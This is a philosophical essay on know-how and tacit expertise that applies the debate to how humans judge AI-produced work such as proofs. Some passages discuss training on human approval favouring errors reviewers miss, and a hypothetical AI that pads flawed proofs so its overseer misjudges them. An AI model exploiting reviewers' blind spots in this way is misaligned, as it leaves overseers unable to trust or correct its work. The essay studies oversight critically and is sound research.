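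Ryle holds that a critic must have some mastery of the craft she judges, but a wine-taster can judge wine without knowing how to make it. Ryle could reply that tasting is a craft of its own. If he said the same of refereeing, though, his requirement would mean only that a critic must be good at criticism. The requirement is more plausible for judging reasoning, because a reader who sees that a conclusion follows has made the inference herself. She can't follow a proof without doing some mathematics.

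The intellectualist has the opposite problem, because the truth condition counts too many people as critics. An editor who can't read the paper may know a way to tell good proofs from bad, by sending them to the reviewer. In some conversations we would say that he knows how to tell, but he isn't a critic. An intellectualist can exclude him by counting only ways in which the person assesses the argument herself, but for proofs that means requiring much of what Ryle required.

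The two views also have different implications when an AI system's work goes beyond what the overseer could do herself. If Ryle is right, we should expect her to follow the work less and less well as it moves further beyond what she has mastered. On the intellectualist view, what matters is whether her way of spotting flaws still works. Suppose it relies on signs that human authors leave when they are bluffing, and the AI leaves none. Then it is no longer a way for her to spot flaws in the AI's papers, so she can't know that it is, however experienced and sure she is.

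### Is evaluating work easier than producing it?

Many plans for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), a defence of OpenAI's strategy at the time, contains the best-known statement of this assumption. If it is true, people can leave much of alignment research to AI systems and spend their own time checking the work.

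Part of the support for the idea that checking is easier than doing comes from computer science. Most computer scientists believe that P is not equal to NP, which would mean that there are many problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture can't show that most work is easier to check than to do. Some work is harder to check. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop.

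Leike also appeals to everyday cases, such as football viewers who can tell which team is winning and shoppers who can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, and reviewing it takes perhaps 12. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5 percent of them. Both committees could also agree on a wrong decision.

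The examples from sport show that Leike's view is compatible with Ryle's, though the two can seem to conflict. Leike says you can tell who is ahead at chess by looking at material and position, though he admits that evaluating a position well can be difficult. Ryle's ignorant spectator could learn in a minute to count the pieces but still wouldn't see why a sacrifice was clever.

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, distinguishes between bounded and unbounded checks. Suppose someone claims that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the vector (1, 1). A student can do the multiplication, get (3, 3), and confirm the claim without knowing how to find such vectors. There is no such test for whether a step in a proof is valid or merely plausible. Osano thinks that judging this takes about as much competence as writing the proof, and sometimes more, since avoiding a plausible error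 is easier than spotting one already on the page.

This seems to conflict with Ryle's second proviso, but Ryle was thinking mainly of people who follow good work, such as a schoolboy guided by Euclid. A plausible bad proof misleads its reader. Still, Osano's claim is too strong as a general rule. The colleague who found the bad lemma had to understand the bound and its range, but he may not have been able to write the rest of the paper.

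Those who claim that checking work is easier than producing it accept that there are exceptions. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it was good for people. Preparing an answer key or a good set of tests beforehand can make checking much quicker. In his essay, Leike warns that work deliberately constructed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. If a program might contain a hidden trap and nobody dares to run it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the trap.

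The best recent defence, Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), argues more narrowly that people don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They need an AI researcher that they can trust and that is about as good as they are. Leike says they will be able to read and understand its work because alignment research is their own field. The critics would then have all the mastery that Ryle requires. Leike concedes that many current methods won't work in the same way once people no longer understand what the models are doing, and he reports little progress on hard tasks that lack clear criteria of success.

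Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that even then mastery may not be enough. Training on human approval favours work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, and some of their arguments may rest on concepts that people can't grasp. Part of the problem may already be visible in software, where, according to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), verifying what coding agents produce has become harder than producing it.

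Ryle's account of chess supports the worry about unfamiliar mistakes. He says that players can follow one another's games partly because they know one another's methods. The reviewer's twenty years have made her familiar with the methods of human mathematicians, but a machine that is only as good as they are may still go wrong in other ways. Leike's argument shows that she could understand the machine's work, but not that she would notice its mistakes. We need experiments to find out how often human judges notice them.

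### A checked proof and an understood one

In mathematics, computers can sometimes do the checking. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that a smooth flow can break down, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It released the proof in a written version and a formal version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

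Lean does on a large scale what the checker in the last section did with five lines about even numbers. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a step looks suspiciously easy, and someone who has never studied fluids can run the check. If the AI-written paper in our example had come with a formal version, the check would have failed at the step that misuses the bound, and the editor would have known where to look without anyone having to sense that something was wrong.

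A proof can be correct even if hardly anyone understands it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper was not written for humans. Because a computer has checked the proof, mathematicians can know that the theorem is true without yet being able to say which steps were clever or how to use the ideas elsewhere.

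Lean confirms that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone who knows the subject must also judge whether that statement expresses the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole.

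## Whether knowledge that cannot be put into words can be knowledge of a fact

A failed check in Lean would have pointed the editor to the bad step, but the reviewer can't. If the editor asked how she catches bad proofs in general, she could mention a few habits that any careful referee has and not much more. Stephen Schiffer, Michael Devitt, Charles Wallis and others have used silence of this kind against intellectualism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, their argument comes to this:

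1. Anyone who knows a fact can, at least in principle, put it into words.
2. Many skilled people can't put into words how they do what they do.
3. So their know-how isn't knowledge of a fact.

The first premise comes partly from psychology, where "declarative" memory is roughly whatever a person can declare or bring to mind. In everyday speech, however, we say that a dog knows that its owner is arriving, or that a baby knows that its mother is in the room, though neither can say so. A defender could limit the premise to people who can talk, since such a person who knows that Turin is in Italy can normally say so. The limited premise would still apply to the reviewer, since she can talk.

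Intellectualists sometimes answer that people learn to do things from manuals. This shows that some know-how can be put into words, but the argument against them requires only that some can't.

### "This is the way I do it"

Jerry Fodor gave a better answer in 1968. He thought the argument confuses knowing how to do something with knowing how to explain how one does it. Explaining is a further skill, which Ryle's sailor boy probably lacks.

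According to Schwartz and Drayson, Fodor also thought that the silent expert might have tacit knowledge of rules. He compared the mind to a computer, which can multiply by running through a sequence of operations according to rules, and people might run through similar sequences without being able to report them. Devitt thinks it more likely that the rules of a skill are "embodied but unrepresented". In a coin-sorting machine, for example, coins roll past a row of slots, the narrowest first, and each drops through the first slot wide enough for it. We could easily write down the rule the machine sorts by, but nothing inside the machine stores a statement of it. If the reviewer's skill works like that, she is silent because she has no stored rule to report.

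Fodor's distinction removes the main reason for accepting the first premise, but it doesn't show that the tacit rules exist, or that a rule stored in the reviewer's brain would be something *she* knows.

Stanley attacks the second premise instead. He imagines a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights left-handed opponents (southpaws). The boxer can still act out what he does and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." In saying this, he states a fact that he knows. If someone objects that the sentence means little without the demonstration, Stanley can reply that much ordinary knowledge is put into words the same way. "This is the tool for the job" and "That is going to be trouble" also state facts, but mean little to anyone who can't see what the speaker is pointing at.

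The encyclopedia raises a difficulty for this reply. On any one occasion, a person may use only part of her way of doing something. Suppose the boxer throws a few jabs and circles to his left. He would do something quite different if his opponent rushed him, but that hasn't happened, so he hasn't shown that part of his technique. The word "this" then seems to refer to the jabs and the circling rather than his general way of fighting southpaws.

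Stanley might say that we often refer to a whole by pointing at a part, as when someone holds up one volume and says "This encyclopedia is out of date". That works because everyone can tell which encyclopedia the volume belongs to. But a few jabs belong to many ways of fighting, and something has to settle which one the boxer means. The obvious candidate is what he is disposed to do when somebody rushes him, which is what a Rylean calls his know-how. So the boxer may well state a fact, but he may be able to do so only because he already has the skill.

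The reviewer cannot demonstrate her method as the boxer can, because reading has no visible technique. She could say "This is how I do it" while looking at page 12, and a student beside her would learn nothing. In another reply, which allows for this, intellectualists say that people may be unable to put into words the practical concepts they use to think of a method, even when the thought is about a fact. This reply relies on practical modes of presentation, so it can be no stronger than the account of those modes.

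### What ball-catchers believe

A related argument is that skilled people often seem to lack true beliefs about how they do things, which they should have if know-how is knowledge of a fact and people believe whatever facts they know. Michael Brownstein and Eliot Michaelson give the example of ball players, whose eyes jump ahead of the ball at least once while it is in the air. These jumps are part of how the players catch, but the players don't believe they make them and will say they watch the ball all the way.

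One reply is that a person can have both true and false beliefs about her method. Suppose a man drives home by the same roads every evening and thinks they take him past the church, which is actually one street over. He still believes, correctly, that *this* is a way home. Similarly, the ball player may believe that *this* way of following the ball tends to work, whatever else she thinks about her eyes.

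Robert Stalnaker's account of belief supports a stronger reply. On this account, to believe that p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if p and your other beliefs were true. Suppose Athena intentionally catches the ball by method m in game after game, and m includes the eye jumps. She is disposed to do what m requires, which gets her what she wants if m is a way of catching balls. So she believes that m is a way for her to catch the ball, although she would deny it if someone described m to her.

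This may credit people with too many beliefs. Susie smokes to annoy Joe and succeeds only because she taps on the packet, which she is disposed to do whenever she wants to annoy him. In a world where tapping annoys Joe, that gets her what she wants. It would follow that she believes tapping is a way to annoy him, even though she has never noticed that she taps. An intellectualist can answer that Athena catches the ball intentionally, while Susie doesn't intentionally annoy Joe by tapping. That seems right, but Athena doesn't intend her eye jumps any more than Susie intends the tapping, so the intellectualist needs to explain why the jumps belong to an intentional method and the taps don't.

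Stalnaker accepts that intellectualism about know-how then goes with a rather unintellectual view of belief and knowledge. That view also brings intellectualism closer to Ryle's position. If believing a fact about one's method largely consists in being disposed to use the method, a Rylean might ask what the two sides still disagree about.

This casts doubt only on the reviewer's beliefs about her method, not on her belief that the proof fails, since she holds that belief openly. She may think she reacts to hard steps that look too easy when she reacts to something else, and she could be wrong about this for her whole career and still catch bad proofs.

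### The patient who learnt to draw in a mirror

Critics of intellectualism also appeal to the case of H.M., a patient with memory loss. In 1953 surgeons removed the hippocampus and some neighbouring tissue from both sides of his brain to relieve his severe epilepsy. Afterwards he couldn't form lasting memories of facts or events, but Brenda Milner reported in 1962 that he could still learn a new skill. Over ten trials, he got better at tracing the outline of a five-pointed star while seeing the star, the pencil and his hand only in a mirror.

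Psychologists took this as evidence of two memory systems, a declarative one for facts and events and a procedural one for skills. Devitt and others use the distinction as follows:

1. The procedural system is distinct from the declarative system.
2. The procedural system holds all of a person's know-how for movements.
3. The declarative system holds all of a person's knowledge of facts.
4. So some know-how does not require knowledge of facts.

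Pavese, and Stanley with the neuroscientist John Krakauer, reject the second premise because Milner reported that H.M. couldn't begin each trial until someone had told him again what the task was. Without that factual knowledge he could not trace the star intentionally, so his know-how seems to have drawn on both systems.

The objection has some merit, but the instructions don't explain why H.M. was better by the tenth trial, since he also heard them before the first, when he was at his worst. He had learnt something, but not as a fact that he could remember and report. This suggests a more modest conclusion, which Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept, that such know-how involves more than declarative knowledge. Levy (2017), in *Embodied savoir-faire*, calls intellectualism "only half right" for this reason. On his view, know-how typically requires both knowledge of facts and motor representations,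 which guide movement and represent the world without having the form of propositions. Stephens and Felix (2020), in *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How*, go further and argue that know-how and knowledge of facts are distinct forms of knowledge.

Intellectualists can resist even the modest conclusion in two ways. Yuri Cath suggests that know-how requires the procedural part but does not contain it, much as a pianist needs supple fingers. That is hard to accept in H.M.'s case, because his improvement looks like learning rather than a gain in flexibility. Pavese thinks that the motor representations are practical representations of the task that need no concepts, and so belong in an intellectualist theory.

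Stanley has also given a reply that does not dispute the second premise. Scientists divide declarative memory into memory for general facts and memory for particular episodes, and both kinds have facts as their content. He suggests that procedural memory could be a third store, containing facts about ways to act. Schwartz and Drayson answer that this shows only that the view is consistent with the science. The critics had argued that the best theories of procedural memory don't need propositions, and the possibility that procedural memory contains them doesn't answer that argument.

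H.M. trained his hand and drew a smoother line, but the reviewer's skill produces a judgement, which can be true or false. Her case is closer to psychologists' experiments on people who make judgements but cannot give their reasons.

### Judging strings of letters

Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967, in a report on how people learn artificial grammars. Arthur Reber wanted a laboratory version of the way people learn a language, according to *Implicit Learning* by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues. Participants study strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules. The experimenter then tells them that there were rules and asks them to sort new strings by whether they obey them.

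A very simple grammar might require an M, then any number of Xs or none, then exactly two Vs, then an R. It allows MVVR, MXVVR and MXXXVVR. It forbids MVXVR, where an X comes after a V, and MXVR, which has only one V. The grammars in the experiments are more complicated, with several branching paths. According to *Intact Implicit Learning in Schizophrenia*, people in most studies classify about 60 to 80 percent of the new strings correctly even though they can't report the rules. Guessing would give 50 percent.

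Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge that people might be unable to report. *Structural knowledge* is knowledge of how the strings are built, for example that an M can come first. *Judgement knowledge* is knowledge that a particular string does or doesn't have that structure. A person may be aware of their judgement knowledge but not their structural knowledge, which Dienes and Scott call intuition. For example, native speakers can often tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing why. In the reviewer's case, judgement knowledge corresponds to her verdict, and structural knowledge would be her knowledge of what sound proofs are like.

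Their first experiment had 25 volunteers. Each of them copied out 18 strings, seeing each string for five seconds, and then classified 58 test strings twice. There were two grammars. Half the test strings came from each, and the strings that were correct for one group of volunteers were incorrect for the other, so nobody could do well just by preferring strings that looked neat. After every answer, the volunteers ticked a box to report what it was based on:

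- *Guess* meant that they might as well have flipped a coin.
- *Intuition* meant that they had some confidence in the answer but no idea why it was right.
- *Rules* meant that they had used a rule they could state if asked.
- *Memory* meant that they remembered particular strings or parts of strings.

(There was also a box for knowledge they had before the experiment, which nobody used.)

The volunteers got 64 percent of the strings right. They attributed 81 percent of their answers to guessing or intuition, and they did better than chance on both kinds, with 65 percent correct overall. They did better still when they cited a rule or a memory, getting 76 percent right. But volunteers who cited rules or memories were more likely to get the same string wrong twice, presumably because people who follow a mistaken rule make the same error each time.

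In the second experiment, 80 people also rated their confidence between 50 and 100 percent. When they gave 50 percent, meaning they were only guessing, they were still right 57 percent of the time. So some of them had learned something without being aware even of the judgement knowledge. The experimenters had told half of the participants to look for rules during training, and had made half call out random numbers in time with a metronome. Neither task changed accuracy on answers people put down to guessing or intuition, which stayed at around 60 percent. Answers based on rules and memories were generally more than 70 percent correct, but this fell to 60 percent among people who had to do both tasks at once. This is some evidence that the boxes track a real difference and not just how willing people were to explain their answers.

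Psychologists call these results knowledge because they are better than chance. Epistemologists would want more, since someone who is right about two strings in three doesn't know, of each string she rejects, that it breaks the rules. But the experiments do show that people can have a definite judgement, and some justified confidence in it, without access to whatever produced it.

### How much people can say when asked differently

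Perhaps the participants knew more than they reported. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, suspected that the participants had simply noticed which pairs of letters occur together. In the toy grammar above, someone who had learned the pairs MX, XV, VV and so on would reject MVXVR because she had never seen VX. But she would wrongly accept MXVR because every pair in it is familiar.

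In their first experiment, some people studied whole strings and others studied only a list of the permitted pairs, from which nobody could have worked out the complicated rules. The two groups judged new strings equally well. In the second, the forbidden strings contained only permitted pairs in the wrong places, like MXVR, and people's judgements were very poor, though still better than chance. In the third, the pairs that people consciously recognised were enough to account for their performance on a standard test. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, similarly found that people's assessments of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for how the same people classified whole strings.

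These results are strong evidence against the idea that people unconsciously absorb the whole grammar, but weaker evidence against Dienes and Scott, who leave open whether structural knowledge consists of rules, fragments or something else. A person might recognise XV as familiar when she sees it alone but not know that its familiarity made her accept a longer string, so she could truthfully tick "intuition".

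The results also weaken the argument from silence. Its second premise relied on what skilled people can say when asked how they do it, which is a hard question to answer. Participants who fail to state any rules may still be able to say which fragments they have seen before, and that is knowledge of facts. Before concluding that an expert has nothing to report, we should ask her about the parts.

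### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists have years of training, while the participants in these studies had a few minutes. Some radiologists say that certain images look bad to them before they have found anything in particular. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested 49 breast-imaging specialists in four experiments. Each radiologist saw a mammogram for half a second, clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality, and rated how likely the mammogram was to contain one. The cancers were subtle, and the images did not include the bright specks that anyone might spot.

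The researchers measured performance by d′, which is 0 for someone who can't tell abnormal images from normal ones. The average d′ was 1.14 for 14 radiologists who saw both of a woman's breasts, and 1.16 for 15 radiologists who saw only one. Someone with either score would be right about 72 percent of the time if they saw equal numbers of normal and abnormal images and had no bias towards either answer. But the radiologists couldn't say where the abnormality was. In the first experiment they clicked on the right region 21 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for random clicking.

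The radiologists could do the task even when the image contained no lesion, though less well. Their d′ was 0.59 when they had to distinguish the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in her other breast from the breasts of healthy women. Dense tissue is associated with a higher risk of cancer, so the researchers checked whether the radiologists were just responding to density. They found almost no correlation between density and the ratings, and concluded that the signal is spread widely through the tissue.

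This resembles the case of the reviewer who senses a flaw but can't locate it. However, Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, doubt that people detect a mass without any idea where it is. They point out that failing to find an effect isn't evidence that there is none, and that a click just outside a lesion counts as a miss even if the radiologist had roughly the right place. They tested 12 experienced readers on 160 mammograms, half normal and half with a single clear-cut mass. After a quarter-second look, readers who correctly reported a mass clicked on it about 35 percent of the time when the surrounding tissue was fatty and about 11 percent when it was dense. Random clicks would have hit it 4.4 percent of the time.

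Carrigan and colleagues also allowed for lucky guesses. Suppose a reader calls 20 percent of normal images abnormal. She will presumably do the same with about 20 percent of the abnormal images in which she sees nothing, and each of those will look like a case of detecting a mass without locating it. In the dense images, which were most like those Evans and colleagues had used, such cases were no more common than guessing would produce.

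So the radiologists in the earlier study may have had a vague idea of the location in many cases. The criticism doesn't explain the results for the opposite breast, where there was no mass to locate. The two studies also used different abnormalities. Evans and colleagues included tissue distortions with no definite edge, while Carrigan and colleagues used only distinct masses.

Later studies have confirmed the signal and shown that it is weak. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) found that 27 radiologists did better than chance, while 23 untrained students did not, even with unlimited viewing time. Radiologists who gave a first impression with no time limit took about five and a half seconds per image and did not clearly do better than those who had half a second.

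Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, had 39 readers rate the same 160 images twice, about seven weeks apart. Given one random image with cancer and one random normal image, a reader had about a 73 percent chance of rating the cancer image as more abnormal in the first round and 72 percent in the second. But readers often rated the same image differently the second time. Only 13 of them reached the minimum consistency that researchers usually accept, and readers agreed with one another even less than with their own earlier ratings.

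Strong impressions of abnormality were more useful. A quarter of the images showed cancer, a quarter were normal, and the rest were earlier images of women who were later found to have cancer. Among the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal, an average of 11 showed cancer and 2 were normal. Among the 20 rated least abnormal, 5 showed cancer and 4 were normal, so a reader who sensed nothing wrong had learnt almost nothing. The researchers advise radiologists to keep searching in that case.

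Although radiologists can't say what they are responding to, somebody else may be able to. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* (2023) reports that computer measurements of the whole image predict how abnormal it will seem to a radiologist at first glance. If so, the cues can be described.

### What the reviewer can put into words

The argument from silence is about people who can't state what they are supposed to know. The reviewer can't state her cues or give a diagnosis, but she has stated her verdict, "The proof fails," and the editor understands it. Even if people could put every fact they know into words, that would be no reason to deny that she knows the proof is flawed. A Rylean can agree, because a skill that isn't knowledge of facts could still give someone knowledge of a fact. A volunteer who ticks "intuition" and writes "ungrammatical"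 next to a string is in the same position as the reviewer, and so is a radiologist who rates an image as almost certainly abnormal but clicks in the wrong place.

The argument is stronger against the claim that her *know-how* is knowledge of a fact. The fact would be that this is a way for her to spot flawed proofs, and she can state it only by using "this" to refer to something nobody else can observe. She may also have used only a small part of her usual method on this paper. Stanley's boxer example shows that such a sentence can state a fact, but not that knowing the fact makes her good at her job.

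The editor could also send the sections back one at a time and ask how comfortable she is with each, instead of asking why she thinks the proof fails. She might be uneasy only about the seventh, just as people who can't state a grammar may still recognise fragments of it. That would give the editor part of a diagnosis that she didn't know she had.

If she is equally uneasy about all of them, she may be responding to something that runs through the whole paper, just as the radiologists seem to have responded to something present even in the healthy breast. Her verdict would still be true, and she could still state it, but the bad lemma might have played no part in it. She can't check, because she doesn't know what her cues are.

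## Luck, contrary evidence and testimony

If the bad lemma played no part in the reviewer's verdict, she was right by luck, which would normally stop her verdict from being knowledge. It is less clear that luck can stop someone from knowing how to do something, and this gives us a way to test intellectualism. Knowledge of a fact can't rest on luck, contrary evidence can take it away, and people usually pass it on just by telling each other. Stanley accepts that know-how should behave the same way if it is a kind of knowing-that. He and Williamson said in 2001 that if it behaved too differently, one might suspect them of redrawing Ryle's distinction in other terms.

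### The lucky light bulb

Stanley and Williamson offer an example in which luck seems to prevent know-how. Bob learns to fly in a simulator from Henry, an impostor who means to give him bad advice and has fitted the controls with a randomising device. By chance the device changes nothing, and Henry is so incompetent that his advice turns out to be correct. Stanley and Williamson say there is a good sense in which Bob doesn't know how to fly. Ted Poston disagrees, because Bob would handle a real plane as well as anyone who had taken a proper course.

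Cath (2008), in *A Practical Guide to Intellectualism*, argued that people can know how to do something without knowing the corresponding fact. Cath's best-known example, from 2011, resembles Bob's. Charlie wants to change a light bulb but knows almost nothing about bulbs, so he consults *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. Its disgruntled author filled the book with misleading instructions, but a computer error at the printer's replaced the light bulb entry in a single copy with random text that happened to give clear and accurate instructions. Charlie has that copy. Cath says that Charlie now knows how to change a bulb, but doesn't know that the method it describes is a way to change one, because his belief is true only by luck.

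Stanley replies that the argument proves too much. Suppose Charlie wants to know where to buy bulbs in Syracuse, and a similar printing error has put the right directions into an equally bad guide to the city's shops. We are just as inclined to say that he knows where to buy them, and "knows where" reports knowledge of a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an example of John Hawthorne's, in which a teacher gives each child in a class a note with the name of a city, and only one note has "Vienna" on it. The child with that note seems to know the answer to "What is the capital of Austria?", despite being right by luck.

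This reply protects intellectualism but weakens the linguistic argument for it. If Charlie knows where to buy bulbs without knowing that any particular shop sells them, then knowing the answer to a question doesn't always require knowing a fact, and the argument's second premise is false. Stanley could say instead that we speak loosely in all these cases. But then he must also say that Charlie, who can now change every bulb in the house, doesn't strictly know how to.

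### Luck in the surroundings

Carter and Pritchard, in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck*, think it matters whether luck is *intervening* or *environmental*. Suppose a farmer mistakes a big hairy dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog. His luck is intervening, because it comes between his looking and his being right. Now suppose he is looking at a real sheep, but the field is full of dogs he would have mistaken for sheep. His luck is environmental, because his eyesight explains why he is right, but he could easily have looked at a dog instead. Most epistemologists think that in both cases he doesn't know there is a sheep in the field.

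Carter and Pritchard agree with Stanley that Charlie doesn't know how to change a bulb in Cath's story, where the luck is intervening. They then change the story so that he happens to pick the only reliable guide from a shelf of fakes. If he later found out about the fakes, they say, he would have no reason to think he hadn't known how to change a bulb, but if he had got directions to a shop in the same way, he would be less confident that he had known where to buy one. They conclude that environmental luck rules out knowledge of facts but not know-how. The contrast with "knows where" is rather weak, though, because a man who followed correct directions from a reliable guide might well insist that he had known where he was going.

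Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, tested such judgements on philosophers, whom they recruited through blogs, and on members of the public. Each of the 448 people in the final sample read one of eight stories, four of which were about know-how. In two of these, Charlie takes a home-repair book from a library shelf where either every copy is reliable or pranksters have replaced all but one with fakes. In the other two, Kenneth asks someone at a kite club how to build a kite, and either all the apparent experts there are real or only one is. Participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether the character knew how to do the job, and whether he knew *that* the method he had read or heard was a way to do it. These are the averages for both jobs together:

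| | Lucky | Not lucky |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how: graduate degree in philosophy | 5.20 | 4.16 |
| Knows how: less training | 5.56 | 4.89 |
| Knows that: graduate degree in philosophy | 4.40 | 5.85 |
| Knows that: less training | 5.78 | 5.87 |

As Carter and Pritchard would expect, luck lowered the trained philosophers' ratings for knowing-that by almost a point and a half, but not their ratings for know-how. People with less training hardly reacted to luck when they rated knowing-that. But both groups rated know-how higher when the character had been lucky, which is hard to explain on any theory. Carter and colleagues suggest that participants, who answered both questions, were contrasting the two. Surprisingly, the lowest figure, 4.16, is for a character with perfectly reliable instructions. Perhaps many philosophers doubted that anyone learns how to do a job just by being told.

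All the lucky stories used environmental luck, so the study doesn't show what people think of Cath's original case. By contrast, the experiments Pavese, Henne and Beddor report in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action* support the view that luck can undermine both know-how and intentional action.

Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, also has an argument that relies less on intuitions about cases:

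1. If someone does something intentionally, it is under her control.
2. If her success is too lucky, it is not under her control.
3. If she acts on a belief about how to do it that is true only by luck, her success is too lucky.
4. So nobody acts intentionally on such a belief.

Know-how goes with being able to act intentionally, so on this argument Bob doesn't know how to fly and Charlie doesn't know how to change a bulb. Carter and Shepherd deny that control requires knowledge. The third premise also looks doubtful. Pavese defends it by saying that a lucky belief could easily have been false, so a person who acts on it could easily fail. But Charlie's belief that *this* is a way to change a bulb could not easily have been false, since bulbs would have worked the same way whatever happened at the printer's. Although he could easily have ended up with a *different* belief, he will succeed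 as often as anybody else once he has the right one.

The reviewer's training could have been lucky in this way. Suppose she learnt to read proofs from the only careful supervisor in a bad department, whom she chose because his office was near the stairs. She would still seem to know how to spot a flawed proof. Luck is a bigger problem when it, rather than her skill, makes a particular verdict correct, as when a harmless symbol makes her suspect a proof whose real error is elsewhere.

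Intellectualists can accept that know-how tolerates luck. In 2015 Cath suggested that know-how might be a practical sort of knowing-that which, unlike the theoretical sort, is possible in Gettier cases. The suggestion is consistent, but accepting it means giving up one of the properties that Stanley said know-how should share with other knowing-that.

### Susie and the overseer who tracks length

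In Hawley's example, Susie annoys Joe every time by tapping without noticing it. Her success isn't a fluke, but she still doesn't seem to know how to annoy him. Carter and Czarnecki, in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, note that cases of reliable ability without know-how are now often used against Ryleans.

An overseer could be in Susie's position. Suppose an AI system pads its proofs when it can't get an argument to work. It has written 100 proofs, half of them flawed, and 45 of the flawed ones and 5 of the sound ones are more than forty pages long. The overseer reads them all attentively and grows uneasy about the long ones. She thinks she is sensing weak arguments, but long proofs tire her and she mistakes the tiredness for doubt. She still judges 90 of the 100 proofs correctly.

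It still seems wrong to say that she knows how to spot flaws. If the editor cut the padding from a flawed proof, or added twenty pages of harmless examples to a sound one, her verdict would change although the argument had not. If the system's developers trained it to be brief, she would pass everything. A Rylean can explain this as Ryle explained marksmanship, by looking at what happens when the target moves. She is disposed to react to length, and that catches flaws only while the system keeps padding.

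The intellectualist has more trouble. One explanation is that the overseer has a false belief about how she senses flaws, but the reviewer may also be wrong about her own cues. Stanley's boxer also needs only to say "This is the way I do it." If the reviewer can use "this" to refer to whatever she does when she reads, so can the overseer, and what she says will be true of this system's papers. An intellectualist could answer that the overseer's belief in her method is true only by luck, since she would trust her unease just as much if the long papers were the sound ones. That is a good answer, but it requires know-how to be incompatible with luck, which Cath denies.

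Suppose someone told the overseer about the length. She could then deliberately sort this system's papers by counting pages, and she would know to stop if the padding stopped. Susie would benefit in the same way if someone told her about the tapping. As with the restless graduate student, learning a fact seems to make the difference, and a Rylean can again reply that the fact only lets them use a disposition they already had. But the overseer would still not know how to find a flaw in an argument.

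### Can misleading evidence destroy know-how?

A *defeater* is evidence that takes away a person's knowledge or justification. Even misleading evidence can do this. Carter and Navarro, in *The Defeasibility of Knowledge-How*, illustrate defeaters with an example from John Pollock and Joseph Cruz. You see a book that looks red, and you believe that it is red. If someone tells you that it isn't, you have a *rebutting* defeater, which counts against what you believe. If they tell you that the room has red lighting, you have an *undercutting* defeater, which counts against your way of finding out. If you ignore a warning that you ought to believe, you no longer know that the book is red, even if it is.

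Carter and Navarro argue that contrary evidence doesn't defeat know-how the way it defeats knowledge-that. In their example, Ana and María have worked for years in a grenade factory during the Spanish Civil War. One day they notice that they assemble the grenades differently, because their instructions were ambiguous. Ana's grenades always explode and María's never do, but the front is far away and nobody can tell them this. Ana now has good reason to doubt her method, so she no longer knows that it is a way to make grenades. But she can still make working grenades as she always did, so Carter and Navarro say that she still knows *how* to make them and has lost only her knowledge that she knows how.

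Pavese replies that know-how is tied to the ability to do something intentionally, not to just any ability. If someone asked Ana for a working grenade, she would not know what to do. She could repeat her old procedure and produce one, but she would not be making a grenade intentionally. On this view, she still knows how to carry out *that procedure*, which happens to be a way of making grenades, but she no longer knows how to *make grenades*. She also keeps her knowledge of the fact that matches the first piece of know-how and loses her knowledge of the fact that matches the second.

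This is ingenious, but it fits badly with another claim in the same paper. Pavese allows that people can act intentionally while doubting that they will succeed, such as a man who presses hard on a stack of carbon paper, hoping to sign every copy. He knows only that he is likely enough to succeed, and how likely is enough depends on the task. A baseball player who misses nineteen times out of twenty can still hit the ball intentionally. Ana might reasonably think that her method has an even chance of being the right one. If so, she could assemble a grenade intending it to work, and if it did, she would seem to have made a working grenade intentionally. An intellectualist could then say that she keeps both her know-how and her knowledge of her chances, and that neither was ever knowledge that the method was certain to work.

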